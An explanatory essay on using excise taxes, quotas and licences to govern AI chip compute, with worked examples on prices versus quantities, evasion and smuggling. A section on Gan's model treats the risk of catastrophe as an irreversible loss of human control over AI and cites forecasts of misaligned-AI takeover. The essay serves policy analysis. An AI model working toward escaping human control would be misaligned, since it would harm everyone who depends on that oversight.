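# Taxes, quotas and licences as ways to govern access to AI compute

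## What is AI compute, and how do a tax, a quota and a licence each limit access to it?

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in data centres, in processors built for AI workloads. The owners of these AI chips connect them by the thousand. A government can limit access to compute by charging an excise tax on the chips, capping their number with a quota, or deciding who may have them through licences. Governments have long used the same instruments elsewhere, taxing alcohol, setting quotas for fish and licensing firearms.

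Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights. This requires an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and an AI chip does many of them at once. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less hardware per copy. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. But popular services run so many copies that inference still uses most of the world's AI compute.

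Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of these chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The four American companies outsource manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic wafers that do the computing and joins them to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

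AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

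### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies can make it.

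Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer gives a rough idea of how much outsiders can find without legal powers. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites.

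A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A chip is excludable because whoever has it can disconnect everyone else. While one user occupies the chip, no other user can have the same capacity. In contrast, anyone can copy published algorithms and data at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot recall the copies.

Compute is quantifiable in that officials can count chips and read their speed off a specification, but in practice they mostly rely on what companies tell them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them depend on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

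The narrow chip supply chain makes access to compute easier to regulate. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on. A regulator can therefore watch a handful of factories instead of thousands of customers, and Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips than chips already sold and distributed.

The weak point in the argument for limiting compute is that compute is only a stand-in for capability. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, they would make up for a 20% cut in chips in under three months. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, partly answers this by arguing that efficiency helps everyone, so as long as more compute still produces better models,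 the most capable ones will come from the few developers with the most chips. This eases worries about who leads, but does little for the worry that a particular level of capability is dangerous whoever reaches it.

### Four aims

Governments want different things from control over chips, and an instrument that serves one aim may do nothing for another.

Governments may want to limit total compute so that AI as a whole advances more slowly. Heim and colleagues suggest a mild version, in which a government or an alliance buys a large reserve of compute and uses it to adjust how much the rest of the economy has. Barnett describes a severe version, in which states ban training runs above a set size, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip to its destination.

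Some controls deny compute to particular parties without limiting the total. American export controls on chips for China aim to hamper Chinese developers but do not cap what American companies may buy. Their success depends on who has the chips, so they can work even if the world total keeps rising.

Sometimes a government only wants to know who has AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as groundwork, arguing that governments can be confident no dangerous project is running in secret if they can account for nearly all chips and verify that those chips are being used for something harmless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracing chips through purchase records and sending inspectors to suspicious sites.

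Raising revenue is another aim, but it can conflict with the others, because a government that depends on income from a trade has a reason to want the trade to continue.

### What each instrument fixes

An excise tax is a charge on each unit of a particular good, such as AI chips. The regulator sets the charge, and buyers decide how many chips to buy at the higher price. To collect the tax, the regulator needs an accurate count of sales. To use the tax to reach a chosen quantity, it must also know what chips cost to supply and how sharply buyers cut back as the price rises.

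A quota limits the total quantity that may be made, sold, imported or used. The regulator fixes the number of chips, and the price adjusts. To meet the quota, the regulator needs a reliable count but doesn't need to know demand, although without knowing demand it can't tell how much the cap will cost. The government can auction the rights within the cap or give them away to sellers or users, for instance in proportion to past volumes. If holders may sell their rights, each right is a tradable permit and trading determines who ends up with the chips; otherwise, the first allocation stands.

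A licence is official permission for a named party and a stated use, usually with conditions. The regulator decides who can buy, and the market sets the price and quantity unless the licence also caps the quantity. The officials who issue it must know who the applicant is, who owns or controls the applicant, what the chips are for, and whether any of this changes after delivery.

Each of these rules needs a unit, and the choice of unit matters more for chips than for most goods. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a quota of 80,000 chips would allow 184,000 H100-equivalents if every buyer chose the TPUv7. A flat charge per chip would be lowest, per unit of compute, on the fastest chips. US export rules avoid these problems by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers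 it handles.

Chips last for several years, so a cap on annual sales slows the growth of the stock without shrinking it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If demand keeps growing like that, a fixed cap will restrict buyers more each year.

### A worked example

Take an invented market in which all chips are alike and each costs $30,000 to supply, however many buyers want. (The figure is not outlandish: Epoch AI prices an H100 at $25,000 in the third quarter of 2022.) Let P be the price in thousands of dollars and Q the quantity in thousands of chips, and let demand be

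P = 60 − 0.3Q

The keenest buyer would pay almost $60,000 for a chip, and the price buyers are willing to pay falls by $300 with each additional thousand chips sold. Without any policy, sales continue until the next buyer values a chip at what it costs, which is $30,000. With prices in thousands of dollars and Q in thousands of chips, setting 60 − 0.3Q equal to 30 gives Q = 100, so buyers purchase 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

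Now the government adds a tax of $6,000 per chip. Sellers need $36,000 per chip to cover their cost and the tax, and at that price buyers want 80,000 chips (60 − 0.3Q = 36). If the government instead sets a quota of 80,000, buyers compete for the smaller supply and the price rises to the same $36,000 (60 − 0.3 × 80 = 36). The same buyers get the chips either way. Every tax has an equivalent quota, provided that the regulator knows the demand curve and everyone obeys. Under uncertainty the two are no longer equivalent, and evasion complicates both.

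Under either policy, buyers pay $6,000 more for a chip than it costs to supply. This gap, called the scarcity rent, totals $480 million over 80,000 chips. The policies differ in who receives that money.

| Policy | Chips sold | Cost to a buyer of one more chip | Who receives the $480 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $30,000 | Nobody; there is no rent |
| Tax of $6,000 | 80,000 | $36,000 | The treasury |
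| Quota of 80,000, rights auctioned | 80,000 | $36,000, permit included | The treasury |
| Quota of 80,000, rights free to sellers | 80,000 | $36,000 | The chip sellers |
| Quota of 80,000, tradable rights free to users | 80,000 | $30,000 plus a permit worth $6,000 | The users who received the rights |

Giving out quota rights for free is therefore a large gift to whoever gets them. A chip seller that would oppose a $6,000 tax might welcome a quota that has the same effect on its customers.

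The restriction also destroys some value that no one else gains. The 20,000 unsold chips were worth between $30,000 and $36,000 to their would-be buyers, on average $3,000 more than they cost, so the loss is $60 million. For the restriction to be worthwhile, the benefit of having fewer chips must be at least that large. The loss grows if buyers cannot trade the rights. Suppose a lottery decides which 80,000 of the original 100,000 purchases may go ahead, and the rules forbid resale. The blocked purchases are then a random sample, worth on average $15,000 more than the chips cost, and the loss is $300 million.

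In this market, a tax of $15,000 per chip raises the most money, bringing in $750 million while halving sales to 50,000 chips. A higher tax reduces sales further but raises less money, and a tax of $30,000 stops sales altogether and collects nothing.

The assumption that suppliers can always make another chip for $30,000 is doubtful. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. If there is only enough memory for 80,000 chips, buyers bid the price up to $36,000 even with no policy in place, and the extra $480 million goes to companies along the supply chain. A quota of 80,000 chips would then have no effect. A modest compute tax during a shortage would fall mainly on chip-industry profits. For example, a tax of $6,000 per chip would move the $480 million from those companies to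 the treasury without reducing the number of chips sold.

### Why a licence differs in kind

Suppose the government wants to keep AI chips from one of the buyers, a laboratory that is willing to pay more than anyone else. It wants 10,000 chips and would pay at least $57,000 for each. Under the $6,000 tax, it pays $36,000 per chip and gets all of them. Under a tradable quota, it can buy permits, and in an auction it outbids everyone else. Raising the tax drives out the other buyers first, because they are willing to pay less. At a tax of $27,000 per chip, the price reaches $57,000, sales fall to 10,000, and the laboratory is the only customer left.

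If a licensing officer refuses the laboratory, its 10,000 purchases are lost and the other buyers still take 90,000 chips at the old price of $30,000. There is no scarcity rent, and the treasury gets nothing. Total compute falls only by what the laboratory would have bought, so a licence used in this way is a poor tool for slowing AI as a whole. A government that wants both to block the laboratory and to slow AI as a whole can refuse the licence and cap everyone else at 80,000 chips, which raises the price to $33,000 and creates a rent of $240 million.

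Heim and colleagues warn that central control over compute invites regulatory capture and corruption. The risk seems greatest where officials choose among named applicants or give away valuable rights, and smallest under a flat tax, where they have little to hand out.

Refusing a licence also works only if the applicant is the party that will use the chips. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check the end user after the sale, notice when chips pass through third countries and stop excluded parties from renting the same capacity in the cloud, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Even OpenAI rents most of its compute, from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a rule that licensed only the purchase of chips would cover those companies but not OpenAI.

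## When demand is uncertain, is it better to fix the price or the quantity?

A tax and a quota have the same effect only if the regulator's estimate of demand is right. In the invented chip market, a tax of $6,000 and a quota of 80,000 chips both led to a price of $36,000. Suppose buyers value every chip at $6,000 more than the regulator expected, so that demand is P = 66 − 0.3Q. Under the tax, they still pay $36,000 but buy 100,000 chips (66 − 0.3 × 100 = 36), as many as the regulator originally expected them to buy without a policy. Under the quota, they still get 80,000 chips, but the price rises to $42,000 and the scarcity rent doubles to $12,000 per chip.

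Now suppose demand is $6,000 lower than expected. The tax cuts sales to 60,000 chips. The quota of 80,000 no longer restricts anyone, because buyers want exactly that many at the untaxed price of $30,000. The regulator's error in predicting demand therefore affects the number of chips sold under a tax and the price under a quota.

### Weitzman's rule

The standard way to choose between these two mistakes comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). It considers a regulator who must set either a price or a quantity before learning what compliance will cost, and who cannot change it until the next revision. The model concerns something society wants more of, such as clean air. For chips, this is a cut in sales. The cost of the cut is the value buyers lose by having fewer chips, and the benefit is the harm avoided.

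In the example, the cut is measured from 100,000 chips. The first chip given up was worth barely more than its $30,000 cost, so losing it costs almost nothing. Each further thousand chips cut raises the cost of losing one more by $300, so at a cut of 20,000 that cost is $6,000. If one chip fewer also prevents $6,000 of harm at that point, the $6,000 tax and the 80,000-chip quota are both the right policy on average.

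Then the surprise arrives. With equal odds, demand is $6,000 higher or lower than expected, and the cost of giving up a chip moves with it. Under the quota, nothing happens to the cut. Under the tax, buyers give up fewer chips when chips are worth more to them and more chips when they are worth less. This flexibility saves money. But it also makes total harm swing, and if each additional chip does more harm than the one before, the bad swings cost more than the good ones save. Weitzman's formula adds the two effects:

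Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of the tax over the quota. σ² is the variance of the shock to marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost (positive), and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit (negative, since the first chips removed are the most harmful). The tax is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the quota is better when it is less steep. In the example, σ² is 36 and C″ is 0.3, with money in thousands of dollars and chips in thousands, so the choice between the tax and the quota depends on how fast harm rises.

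| Rise in the harm from one more chip, per thousand chips sold | Best number of chips if demand is high | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $0 | $60 million |
| $300 | 90,000 | $30 million | $30 million |
| $600 | 86,700 | $80 million | $20 million |

Each loss is the shortfall from what a regulator who knew demand in advance would have achieved. When every chip does $6,000 of harm, the tax causes no loss, because it charges buyers for exactly the harm they cause. When the harm from each additional chip rises twice as fast as the cost of cutting back, the quota's loss is $60 million smaller than the tax's.

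Uncertainty about the harm drops out of the formula because it affects both policies equally. A larger variance of demand, σ², increases the loss from choosing the wrong policy but does not change which policy is better.

Weitzman pointed out that the formula is lopsided: fixing the price can be disastrously worse than fixing the quantity if harm rises very steeply or buyers respond very strongly to small price changes, while fixing the quantity can be disastrously worse only under much narrower conditions. He also showed that the case for fixing the quantity is stronger when the regulator does not know how strongly buyers will respond, which seems likely with a first tax on AI chips. The choice matters little when output can hardly change. During a memory shortage, for example, a surge in demand raises the price of chips but not the number produced under either policy.

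When there are many buyers in different circumstances, a price also has an advantage over fixed individual quotas. Weitzman recognised that tradable rights remove this advantage, so the only remaining question is how to control the total quantity.

### Why choose only one number?

Weitzman limited the regulator to a single price or a single quantity because these are simple and familiar, but he conceded that nothing in theory justifies this restriction. Two important replies to his paper drop the restriction.

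Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining tradable permits with a price ceiling and a price floor. The ceiling is a charge that a firm can pay instead of holding a permit, and the floor is a payment for permits it leaves unused. In the chip market, the government might issue 80,000 permits, sell more at $9,000 each, and buy back unused ones at $3,000 each. When demand is high, the ceiling lets sales rise to 90,000. When demand is low, the government buys back 10,000 permits and sales fall to 70,000. If the harm from each additional chip rises by $300 with every thousand sold, these are exactly the right quantities, whereas the tax and the quota each lose $30 million.

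With more than two possible levels of demand, one price ceiling and one price floor can only approximate the right answer, but the combination still works better than either instrument alone. However, the ceiling removes the firm limit on the number of chips. If demand were $12,000 higher than expected, buyers would take 110,000 chips at that ceiling.

Permit schemes can also let firms save permits for later years or borrow from future ones. Weitzman modelled such schemes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, assuming that firms learn their future costs two periods before regulators do. He found that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always gives higher expected welfare than permits that firms can save or borrow.

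Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, went further and argued that quantities do better in Weitzman's analysis only because he compared them with a tax fixed at one rate. They propose a tax rate that follows the harm schedule. In the middle row of the table, the rate would be $3,000 per chip at sales of 70,000, $6,000 at 80,000 and $9,000 at 90,000. Buyers then purchase the right number of chips whatever demand turns out to be. To set this tax, the regulator needs to know the harm schedule but not demand, whereas it needs to know both to choose the best fixed tax or quota. A quota is equivalent to a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it, and there is little reason to think that actual harm has that shape.

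They also argued that, contrary to a common intuition, uncertainty about harm does not justify a hard limit. The regulator should set the tax schedule at expected harm and let buyers act on what they know about their own costs.

The scheme is simplest with one buyer. With many, the right rate depends on their total purchases, so no buyer knows its rate until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell thought this manageable in practice, and pointed out that a government stuck with a flat tax can revise the rate as it observes sales. However, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observed that regulators rarely use the sophisticated pollution-pricing schemes that economists have designed. Revising the rate also works less well for durable goods such as chips. If this year's tax is too low, a higher rate next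 year does not remove the extra chips from data centres, whereas a government that allowed too few chips can allow more later.

### When demand and danger rise together

Weitzman's main result assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. Kaplow and Shavell defended this assumption for pollution, where a chemical's effect on the body has little to do with the price of filters. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, examined the case where the two move together, which Weitzman had already worked out in a footnote. If chips become more valuable just as they become more dangerous, a fixed tax lets more of them through when the danger is higher, so a positive correlation favours the quota.

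For AI, demand and harm could plausibly be positively correlated. A discovery that makes models more capable raises what developers will pay for chips, and it may also raise the damage those models can do. In the top row of the table, every chip does the same harm and the tax is perfect. Suppose now that whenever demand rises or falls by $6,000, the harm per chip does too. The right number of chips is then 80,000 in every case, so the quota makes no mistake, while the tax is off by 20,000 chips in one direction or the other and loses $60 million. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) shows more generally that under correlated uncertainty, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple tax to be the best policy.

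Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several governments act at once, each should still follow the original rule and compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits. This result is also doubtful for AI compute, because it assumes that the uncertainties in different jurisdictions are independent, and an algorithm published in one country is soon available in the others.

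### Planning for the worst case

A regulator may not know which buyers do the harm. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which borrows Weitzman's title, studies a regulator who knows how much different people want a good and how much harm a unit does on average, but not whether the buyers who want it most also do the most harm. The regulator can use any price schedule and judges each by its worst-case performance.

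The best policy is a quantity limit, a ceiling on each buyer if the good is harmful and a floor if it is beneficial. Kang illustrates this with vaccines. A subsidy attracts the people who most want a vaccine, and in the worst case they are careful people who would not have infected anyone. A mandate works regardless of who spreads the disease. But if the regulator knows that the people most eager for the vaccine are also the most likely to spread the disease, a uniform subsidy is best. For a harmful good, a uniform tax is best when the regulator knows that the most eager buyers do less harm than others.

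That is hard to claim for AI chips. The keenest buyer in the earlier example was a laboratory, and a frontier developer plausibly poses more danger per chip than a company running a customer-service model. Kang's result therefore supports limits on how much compute each developer may have. A market-wide cap with tradable permits would not limit each developer, since the laboratory could buy up the permits.

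Kang also extends the argument to the kind of uncertainty Weitzman studied, and finds that the argument favours a quantity control even when the regulator could use the flexible taxes that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. The disagreement is about attitudes to risk. Kaplow and Shavell's regulator minimises expected losses, while Kang's guards against the worst pattern consistent with the evidence, however improbable. A government that thinks a mistake about AI could be irreversible has some reason to side with Kang, but applying the same criterion to every technology would justify a great many limits.

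### Thresholds and smooth harm

Weitzman's examples of sharply curved benefits include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. He thought it unwise to experiment with prices near such points. The equivalent for compute would be an amount just large enough to train a model with some dangerous ability. Harms that build up gradually, such as AI-generated spam or the strain data centres put on electricity supply, look more like the flat rows of the table and suit a tax.

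Suppose that chips do no harm until sales pass 90,000, and then cause $240 million of damage. If demand is high, the $6,000 tax lets through 100,000 chips. The 20,000 chips beyond the quota are worth $180 million more than they cost, which is $60 million less than the damage. If demand is low, the tax blocks 20,000 harmless chips worth $60 million more than they cost. The quota is better by $60 million either way.

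This depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose it could lie anywhere between 60,000 and 100,000 chips with equal probability. Each additional thousand chips then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of causing the $240 million of damage, which is an expected harm of $6 million, or $6,000 per chip. Because each chip in that range adds the same expected harm, the $6,000 tax is better by $60 million on average. A threshold is a good reason for a quantity limit if the regulator has some idea where it is, or plans for the worst case as Kang's regulator does. Believing only that a threshold exists is not enough reason for a regulator who averages over the possibilities.

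A dangerous training run needs many chips working together, and the total number of chips in a country is a poor guide to whether anyone has assembled enough for one. If the aim is to prevent such runs, the natural quantity limit is on the size of a training run or a cluster.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

The lowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites is a threefold improvement per year. At that rate, 80,000 chips can do after one year what 240,000 could do at the start, so a quota that holds the number of chips constant lets capability triple every year. If a model becomes dangerous at the equivalent of 90,000 of today's chips, a quota of 80,000 keeps developers below that point for less than six weeks.

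A tax weakens in the same way, and may weaken faster. If better algorithms make each chip more useful and buyers will pay $6,000 more for it, they will buy 100,000 chips despite the tax, and after a year of threefold progress those chips will do the work of 300,000. Demand could instead fall if buyers needed fewer chips for the same job, but so far chip sales have grown quickly while algorithms improved.

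To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to keep tightening whichever instrument it used. The quota would have to fall from 80,000 chips to about 26,700 after one year and 8,900 after two. Even if demand did not change, the tax would have to rise from $6,000 to $22,000 within the first year. The regulator would also have to know the rate of progress, because at the top of Barnett's range, a sixtyfold improvement per year, the quota after one year would be about 1,300 chips. Chips already in use would add to whatever the new limits allowed.

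Switching between a price and a quantity does not solve this problem. One response is to limit the danger directly.

### Capping the hazard instead of the compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares these approaches in a model of a frontier AI company. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. Better AI also speeds up research, so the same amount of compute advances it ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

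Each month carries some risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The risk grows as models become more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and this uncertainty corresponds to uncertainty about demand in the chip market.

Gan draws the parallel with Weitzman. A ceiling on monthly hazard fixes the danger and lets the length of the delay vary, while rules that fix how the company divides its compute set the dates and let the danger vary. Gan sets both rules to delay development by a year if safety research is as productive as the model's central case assumes. If it is only half as productive, the hazard ceiling causes a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. Under fixed compute shares, the period still ends after 30 months, but with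 more risk. Slowing down is valuable in this model mainly because of what researchers do with the time. If safety research achieves nothing, the fixed shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model.

A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on hazard and a delay of at most a year, about the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan shows that no rule can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as in the central case. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69% of the central case, it can keep both promises by devoting all compute to safety research for a year and then following the original development path. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety.

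At that 69% level, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for the central case at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, and service stops entirely for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the central case, a milder version with 7.5 months of initial safety research also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

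These numbers are calculated from forecasters' judgments, not measured. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year's lead and the judgment from which Gan derives the productivity of safety research. Other forecasts are much lower. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting probability scales down the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so the 57% and 69% bounds stay the same, but the 8% and the 75% change.

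Unlike a chip quota, the hazard ceiling also needs assessors who can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe. Assessors would have an easier job with fixed compute shares, but they would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges is difficult. The company in the model and the buyers in the chip example also obey whatever rule the regulator sets.

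## What happens when diverting the goods earns more than the charge or the penalty costs?

Real firms sometimes disobey, and economists usually explain this as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than spending the same time and money on something else. Offenders needn't have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the satisfaction the person gets from money, expected utility is

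EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to a simple comparison. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the offence and L the loss if somebody does. Evasion pays when

(1 − p)G > pL

In the invented chip market from earlier, a $6,000 tax makes the legal price $36,000. If the government refuses to license a buyer who would pay $60,000 for a chip, anyone who buys one legally and resells it to that buyer for $60,000 gains $24,000. If the authorities catch 5% of such deals, a smuggler succeeds 19 times, on average, for each time he is caught. To deter him, getting caught must cost him more than 19 × $24,000, or $456,000 per chip.

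| Probability of detection | Loss per chip needed to deter a $24,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2,376,000 |
| 5% | $456,000 |
| 10% | $216,000 |
| 25% | $72,000 |
| 40% | $36,000 |

In the bottom row, confiscating the chip is enough, because the smuggler paid $36,000 for it. At 5%, fines, prison or lost business must add a further $420,000 per chip. On a shipment of 1,000 chips that is $420 million, more than most smugglers could pay. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) points out that a state can punish such "judgment proof" offenders only in ways that are costly to itself, such as imprisonment.

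The table suggests a cheap policy of catching very few offenders and punishing them severely. Becker showed that this would be the cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk, since police and courts cost money. But he cited evidence that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means they like risk, so a small chance of a huge penalty deters them less than the table implies. A cautious company with a reputation to lose would be easier to deter.

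### Evading the tax and diverting the chip

In this example, diverting a chip earns more than evading the tax on it. A seller who supplies an ordinary customer without paying the $6,000 tax gains that amount. A smuggler who pays the tax and then diverts the chip to the excluded buyer gains $24,000, the difference between that buyer's offer and the taxed price.

If the government raises the tax to $15,000, the legal price becomes $45,000. Tax evasion and diversion then each earn $15,000 per chip. A higher tax on every sale therefore makes evasion more attractive and diversion less so. But a smuggler who does both, by keeping the chip out of the tax records and then selling it to the excluded buyer, gains $30,000 at any tax rate. The tax discourages diversion only if the government collects it on chips that are later diverted. One way to do this would be to collect it from the few companies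 that make the chips.

A charge that applies only to the restricted buyer works differently, because a smuggler has to undercut a legal price. Suppose the government drops its refusal and lets this buyer purchase chips for $45,000 each, including a $9,000 surcharge. The smuggler can then earn at most $9,000 per chip. With a 5% chance of detection, a loss of $171,000 is enough to deter him, compared with $456,000 under the refusal. Each $1,000 added to the surcharge raises the most he can earn by $1,000, until the surcharge reaches $24,000. At that point the buyer stops buying legally, so the surcharge has the same effect as a ban.

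The government reduces the profit from smuggling here by letting restricted buyers get the chips legally. If it also caps the number of surcharged sales, restricted buyers who miss out will still pay smugglers up to $60,000, and the smuggler's gain on sales to them returns to $24,000.

Smugglers also compete with one another. Becker and colleagues work out the price at which competing smugglers just break even:

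P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Here c is the smuggler's cost for the good, A is what the smuggler spends per unit on avoiding detection, and F is the penalty on top of confiscation. If chips cost $36,000, the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty is $100,000 and the smuggler spends nothing on precautions, the smuggler's price is about $43,200. The excluded buyer pays $7,200 more than a legal customer, so enforcement acts like a tax on this buyer, except that most of the money never reaches the treasury. The trade stops only when the penalty reaches $420,000, which raises the smuggler's price to $60,000. A smaller penalty can still reduce the number of chips the buyer gets if the buyer wants fewer at a higher price.

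### Taxes leak money and quotas leak chips

To compare a tax with a quota, suppose that some firms find it harder than others to hide chips from the authorities. Hiding the first chip costs almost nothing in precautions and expected penalties, and the cost of hiding one more chip rises by $300 for every thousand already hidden.

Under the $6,000 tax, firms hide chips until hiding one more costs as much as the tax, which happens at 20,000 chips. Total sales stay at 80,000 and buyers still pay $36,000, because legal sellers supply the remaining chips at that price. The treasury collects $360 million instead of $480 million. Officials see 60,000 declared sales and may think the tax has cut sales by twice as much as it has.

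Under a quota of 80,000, hidden chips add to the legal supply. They push the price down, which makes hiding less profitable, and the market settles at 10,000 hidden chips and a price of $33,000. Officials see firms using exactly 80,000 permits, which looks like perfect compliance. Their only clue is that a permit sells for $3,000 instead of $6,000, but a fall in demand would have the same effect. If the rules forbid trading in permits, officials have no permit price to observe.

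| Rule | Gain per chip from breaking it | Who receives this gap when firms obey | What officials can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $6,000 | $6,000 | The treasury | Declared sales and tax receipts |
| Tradable quota of 80,000 | $3,000, once evasion has lowered the price | The treasury or the first holders of the permits | Permits used and their price |
| Refusal of a licence to one buyer, with the $6,000 tax on everyone else | Up to $24,000 | Nobody | Applications, legal deliveries and seizures |
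| Surcharge of $9,000 on one buyer, on top of the tax | Up to $9,000 | The treasury | Declared sales to that buyer |

Whoever breaks the rule keeps the gain, minus the cost of hiding the breach. Getting around a refused licence brings a larger gain than evading a tax or a quota. It also leaves officials with less evidence, because sales records show a diverted chip as an ordinary legal sale.

### Which instrument copes better with evasion?

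A regulator who knows how much evasion to expect can set a lower quota to allow for it. In the chip market, a quota of 60,000 leads firms to hide another 20,000 sales, so total sales are 80,000 and the price is $36,000, just as under the tax. Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, found more generally that a tax and a quota work equally well if the regulator knows the cost and benefit curves and sets each optimally, allowing for incomplete enforcement.

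Montero found in a 1999 working paper that incomplete enforcement favours quotas over taxes when the regulator is uncertain about the marginal cost and benefit curves. If the two curves are equally steep, the tax and the quota are equally good under Weitzman's formula, but in Montero's analysis the quota is always better when enforcement is incomplete.

The earlier chip market example with equally steep curves shows how this can happen. The best number of chips is 90,000 if demand is high and 70,000 if it is low, but the tax leads to sales of 100,000 and 60,000. Under the quota of 60,000, firms hide 30,000 chips when demand is high and 10,000 when it is low, so total sales match the best number in both cases. Evasion gives the quota the flexibility that Roberts and Spence wanted from a price ceiling and floor, although the evaders keep the money.

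Hiding chips may also use up real resources. If firms spend the whole cost of evasion on precautions, the waste averages $75 million under the quota and $60 million under the tax. The tax also loses $30 million by allowing the wrong number of chips, so the quota is still better by $15 million.

Montero's result does not cover a regulator who enforces one instrument more strictly than the other. Rohling (2010), in *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities*, studied agreements between countries in which quantity rules are enforced more strictly than price rules. He found that choosing an instrument by the slopes alone can be inefficient in this case. For chips, strictness probably depends on what inspectors can check. They can compare the chips in a data centre with its permits, but to check a tax they also need to trace each payment.

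A regulator does not have to accept evasion. Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009) found that when pollution prices are costly to enforce, the best policy often requires full compliance. It may also require charging firms different prices, because some cost more to police. With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty of just over 19 times the permit price would make hiding chips unprofitable however high demand rose. A regulator could write such a multiple into law for a domestic permit market, where it can observe the price. But the gain from diversion depends on what an excluded buyer will pay, which the regulator cannot observe in any official market.

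### Taxing a good or banning it

Montero compared a tax with a quota that leaves a legal market in place. Becker and colleagues compared a tax with a complete ban, using illegal drugs as their main example, and strongly favoured the tax.

Suppose enforcement raises every smuggler's cost of supplying a chip to $45,000. Under a ban, buyers purchase 50,000 chips at that price, and the $15,000 above the normal cost goes on precautions, confiscated chips and penalties. The government then legalises the trade, taxes each chip at slightly less than $15,000, and threatens tax evaders with the punishments it used against smugglers. Legal sellers can now slightly undercut illegal ones. Buyers purchase about as many chips as before, but the government collects nearly $750 million in tax and few illegal sellers remain.

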